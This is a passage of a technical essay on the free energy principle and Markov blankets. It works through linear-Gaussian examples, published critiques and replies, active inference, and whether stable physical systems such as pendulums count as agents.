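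For a given boundary state b, the average inside and outside states are both −b/2. The two averages need not be equal in general, but the derivation requires a rule, called a synchronisation map, that converts the inside average into the outside one. This map exists only if any two boundary states with the same average inside state also have the same average outside state. When each part is described by a single number, the map fails to exist only if b is correlated with the outside but not the inside.

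The map lets us assign each inside state a "belief" about the outside. In the example, the belief for inside state m is a normal distribution with mean m and variance ½. The free energy is the distance from this belief to the correct distribution P(x | b), measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, minus log P(b, m). Here it comes to

F(b, m) = b²/2 + 2(m + b/2)² + constant.

The first term is the surprise of the boundary state, which is larger for less probable states. The second term is zero when m = −b/2. The average inside state therefore minimises the free energy, and the belief assigned to it is correct given b.

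If a disturbance pushes b to 3, the average free energy, leaving out the constant, rises to 5.5 and then returns to 1.5 as the system settles. Da Costa and colleagues explain that free energy generally falls this way because common states have low free energy, although it can rise temporarily along the way.

To include action, they divide the boundary into sensory states, such as receptors, and active states, such as muscles. For given sensory states, the average active and inside states also minimise the free energy. They interpret the steady state as the system's goal and the active states as a controller that corrects departures from it.

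The proof is about averages. The actual inside state m varies around −b/2, and this variation is unrelated to the outside state x. Using m as an estimate of x would give a mean square error of 1, compared with 0.75 for always guessing 0 and 0.5 for using −b/2.

### One steady state, three patterns of influence

An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process is the continuous-time counterpart of the 0.8 process. Each variable changes at a rate that depends linearly on the current state, with constant random noise. The equations of Da Costa and colleagues allow many such processes to have the same steady state. These three all have the one in the example, if the noise in each variable is independent and adds a variance of 1 per unit of time:

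| Pattern of influence | Rate of change of x | Rate of change of b | Rate of change of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only through the boundary | −x − 0.5b | −0.5x − b − 0.5m | −0.5b − m |
| Also direct | −x − 1.5b − 2m | −0.5x − b − 0.5m | 2x + 0.5b − m |
| None on the outside | −0.67x | −1.17x − b + 0.17m | −b − 1.33m |

Da Costa and colleagues use the process with direct influence to show that such influence can exist despite a Markov blanket. In the last process, the inside is a passive observer, because no change to b or m would affect x.

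The free energy is the same function in all three cases, because it depends only on the steady-state distribution. We therefore cannot use it to determine whether a system passively observes its surroundings or affects them, or whether anyone selected the system for that effect. A record of all three variables over time would show which variables influence which.

### Gaps in the derivation

Friston's 2013 version of the argument assumed that the inside and outside affect each other only through the boundary, and treated this as enough to make the boundary a Markov blanket. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, disprove this with a linear system of four variables: outside, sensory, active and inside. The inside and outside don't directly influence each other, but they still have a correlation of about 0.15 once both boundary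 variables are known. The correlation remains because the inside and outside both retain effects of earlier boundary states, which the current boundary state does not fully reveal.

They also show that the 2013 argument does not guarantee accurate beliefs. Even when its other conditions hold, the belief assigned to an inside state can be arbitrarily far from the correct distribution.

Later versions avoid this problem by assigning the correct belief to the average inside state for a given b, as in the example above. Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples do not apply to these versions, which they consider a different theory. The average inside state is a function of b, so it is unclear why the belief should belong to the inside and not to the boundary.

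Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) reply in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that some of the criticisms "are correct and none confound the FEP". They focus on the difference between exact and approximate inference, and on solenoidal flow, the part of a system's motion that circulates without changing the steady-state distribution.

### How many systems meet the conditions?

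*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) examines linear systems whose parts influence each other weakly. If the inside and outside interact only through the boundary, the boundary is approximately a Markov blanket, but a small dependence between inside and outside remains given the boundary unless particular terms happen to cancel. For example, if every influence has a strength of 0.1 and each part is a single number, the paper's formula gives a remaining correlation of about 0.005.

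Connecting the system's motion to free energy also requires that no solenoidal flow links different parts, which in these systems means that any two parts must influence each other symmetrically. Aguilera and colleagues consider this unrealistic for organisms, which typically affect their surroundings differently from how their surroundings affect them.

Their most serious objection would apply even if all these conditions held. The derivation gives the average rate of change of the outside state for a given b, but some versions treat this as the rate of change of the average outside state, which can be very different. In the process with influence only through the boundary, the outside state averages −b/2 for a given b, so its average rate of change is b/2 − b/2 = 0. Yet the average itself changes whenever b does.

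Aguilera and colleagues find that, when influences are weak, the two agree only if there is no noise and the boundary does not affect the outside. The claim that such a system follows the free energy, taken literally, therefore holds only for a passive observer.

Defenders have also made the weaker claim that systems minimise free energy only on average over many runs. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population's actions maximise fitness on average, which reveals little about what any one organism will do.

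Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, respond by deriving exact conditions for a Markov blanket. They agree that indirect influence alone does not guarantee a blanket, but show that it does if no solenoidal flow links different parts. They also argue that whether suitable systems are rare depends on which systems we consider typical. If each component interacts with only a few neighbours, the terms that would prevent a blanket are increasingly likely to vanish as the number of components grows. They leave testing this in realistic models to future work.

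### Statistical and physical boundaries

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued in 2022 that the literature confuses a statistical boundary, which is a pattern of conditional independence in a probability distribution, with a physical boundary, which is a real interface that limits how the inside and outside affect each other. The examples above show that each can exist without the other. In the process with direct influence, b is a statistical boundary but not a physical one. The counterexample by Biehl and colleagues has a physical interface but no Markov blanket.

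Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, tested for a statistical boundary in a simulation of two reacting chemicals. The chemicals form spots that grow, divide, compete and die. Pearson measured how much the concentration inside a spot revealed about the concentration just outside it, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

| What the observer already knows | Remaining information |
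|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flow of both chemicals across the boundary | 0.130 |
| Concentrations at the boundary | 0.061 |

Knowing the flow increases the dependence between the concentrations on the two sides because the flow reflects their difference. For a given flow, a higher concentration on one side implies a higher concentration on the other.

A thicker boundary separated the inside of a spot from its surroundings much better. Once the observer also knew the concentrations in a surrounding band about as wide as the spot's radius, the inside revealed almost nothing about the area beyond. But the same was true of disks placed where there was no spot, and they needed a thinner band. Pearson concludes that this separation comes from short-range diffusion and is not evidence of inference.

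Pearson also calculated a free energy for the spots, and it rose before they divided and fell afterwards. The equations that generate the spots contain no inference step, so a well-behaved free energy does not show that a system infers anything. The study covers one chemical model and a few possible boundaries, and it summarises each side of a boundary by an average concentration, so it does not rule out a thin Markov blanket for the spots.

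### Replacing snapshots with histories

Another response to the counterexamples is to consider whole histories. In *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), the blanket condition is that the inside and outside are independent given the boundary's entire path over a period. This path includes the earlier boundary states that caused the remaining correlation in the four-variable system.

If the inside and outside start independent, have separate noise and interact only through the boundary, the probability of their joint history splits into two factors. One describes how the inside and active states respond to the boundary, and the other describes how the outside and sensory states respond to it. This factorization is much like the product of policy and response law, and it does not require a steady state.

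The path condition is therefore much easier to meet but less informative about agency, because any two systems that interact through an interface can satisfy it. Some recent work still makes the stronger assumptions. For example, *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) explicitly assumes both a steady state and a Markov blanket at each moment.

### Active inference

Active inference extends the theory to choices among sequences of future actions. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, describe an agent with two models:

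- The prediction model gives the probabilities of future events and observations if the agent takes a given sequence of actions.
- The preference model gives the probabilities the agent would like them to have.

The agent favours the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy, which is the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and preferred events. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent's observations would be even if it knew what was happening outside. Avoiding ambiguity makes the agent seek informative observations, much as someone who has lost their keys at night may look under a streetlight first.

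For example, suppose the heated room is cold, and the chance of warmth an hour later is 0.8 with the heater on and 0.1 with it off. The sensor is equally reliable in warm and cold rooms, so ambiguity does not affect the choice. The risks, in nats, are:

| Preferred chance of warmth | Risk with heater on | Risk with heater off | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 1.76 | On |
| 0.1 | 1.36 | 0 | Off |

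The predictions are the same in both rows, but different preferences lead to opposite choices. The steady-state version cannot separate predictions from preferences because it uses one distribution as both the model of the world and the goal. If the heater stays off permanently and the room is warm one hour in six, the goal in that version is a mostly cold room.

The separation is weaker when researchers use the theory to describe an existing system. Da Costa and colleagues then define the preferences as the probabilities of future events given the agent's history but not its next actions. These probabilities are the average of the predictions for each action, weighted by how likely the agent is to take it. A system that always leaves the heater off would again appear to prefer the cold.

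The designer of an active inference agent can instead choose its preferences independently of what it would otherwise do. It is then an agent in the ordinary sense, because it selects actions for their predicted effects. Biehl and colleagues say their criticisms do not affect models that assume such an agent from the start.

### Is a pendulum an agent?

A pendulum at rest in a still fluid keeps a perfect steady state. Nothing about it varies, so there is nothing to infer and no surprise to reduce.

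Three pendulums hanging in a row in a thick fluid make a better test. Suppose equal springs connect neighbouring bobs, and random collisions with the fluid's molecules keep the bobs moving slightly. The middle bob has the same density as the fluid, so gravity does not pull it back. If the springs have the right strength and we measure the middle bob's displacement in the opposite direction to the other two, the bobs' motion is the process with influence only through the boundary.

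The middle pendulum is then a Markov blanket. On average, the third pendulum encodes the correct belief about the first one's position, and free energy falls after a disturbance. The description therefore fits the pendulums as well as it fits a cell.

One view is that the free energy principle describes everything that lasts, so it does not distinguish agents from other stable systems. *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025), which supports the principle, says that it follows from a tautology, since systems that fail to minimise free energy lose their boundary and stop existing.

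Requiring the system to be out of thermal equilibrium, as living things are, would not help much. Steadily stirring the fluid would keep the pendulums out of equilibrium without making them agents.

The other answer is that agents differ from pendulums in the kind of inference the theory attributes to them. In 2021, Da Costa and colleagues suggested that cognitive systems may need models with more structure than simpler systems do. These models might cover several interacting external systems, or whole trajectories instead of current positions.

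The 2024 paper acknowledges that its basic description fits particles in a heat bath as well as people. It separates the two on the grounds that people are large enough to obey classical mechanics, so a detailed enough description of their environment determines what they do. But this doesn't distinguish people from a large pendulum, which also obeys classical mechanics. The paper also defines an agent's "autonomous" states as those it has agency over, which assumes part of what a definition of agency should explain.

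Planning is a more convincing difference. The forces on a pendulum depend on its current state, whereas an active inference agent compares the predicted results of several possible actions. It can therefore change its policy if it learns that its actions have different consequences, as Kenton and colleagues require of agents. A pendulum cannot do this, although one cannot tell that from its steady state.

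Recent work on living systems looks for the difference between agency and a mere steady state in how a system maintains itself. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) is sympathetic to the free energy principle, but it attributes an organism's boundary to processes such as self-organisation and treats the Markov blanket as a formal description of that boundary. *A Matter of Time* (2026) denies that having a Markov blanket makes a system alive or an agent. It bases agency on organisational closure, in which a system's processes produce and maintain one another. Unlike a pendulum, which does not maintain its own string, a cell repairs the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.
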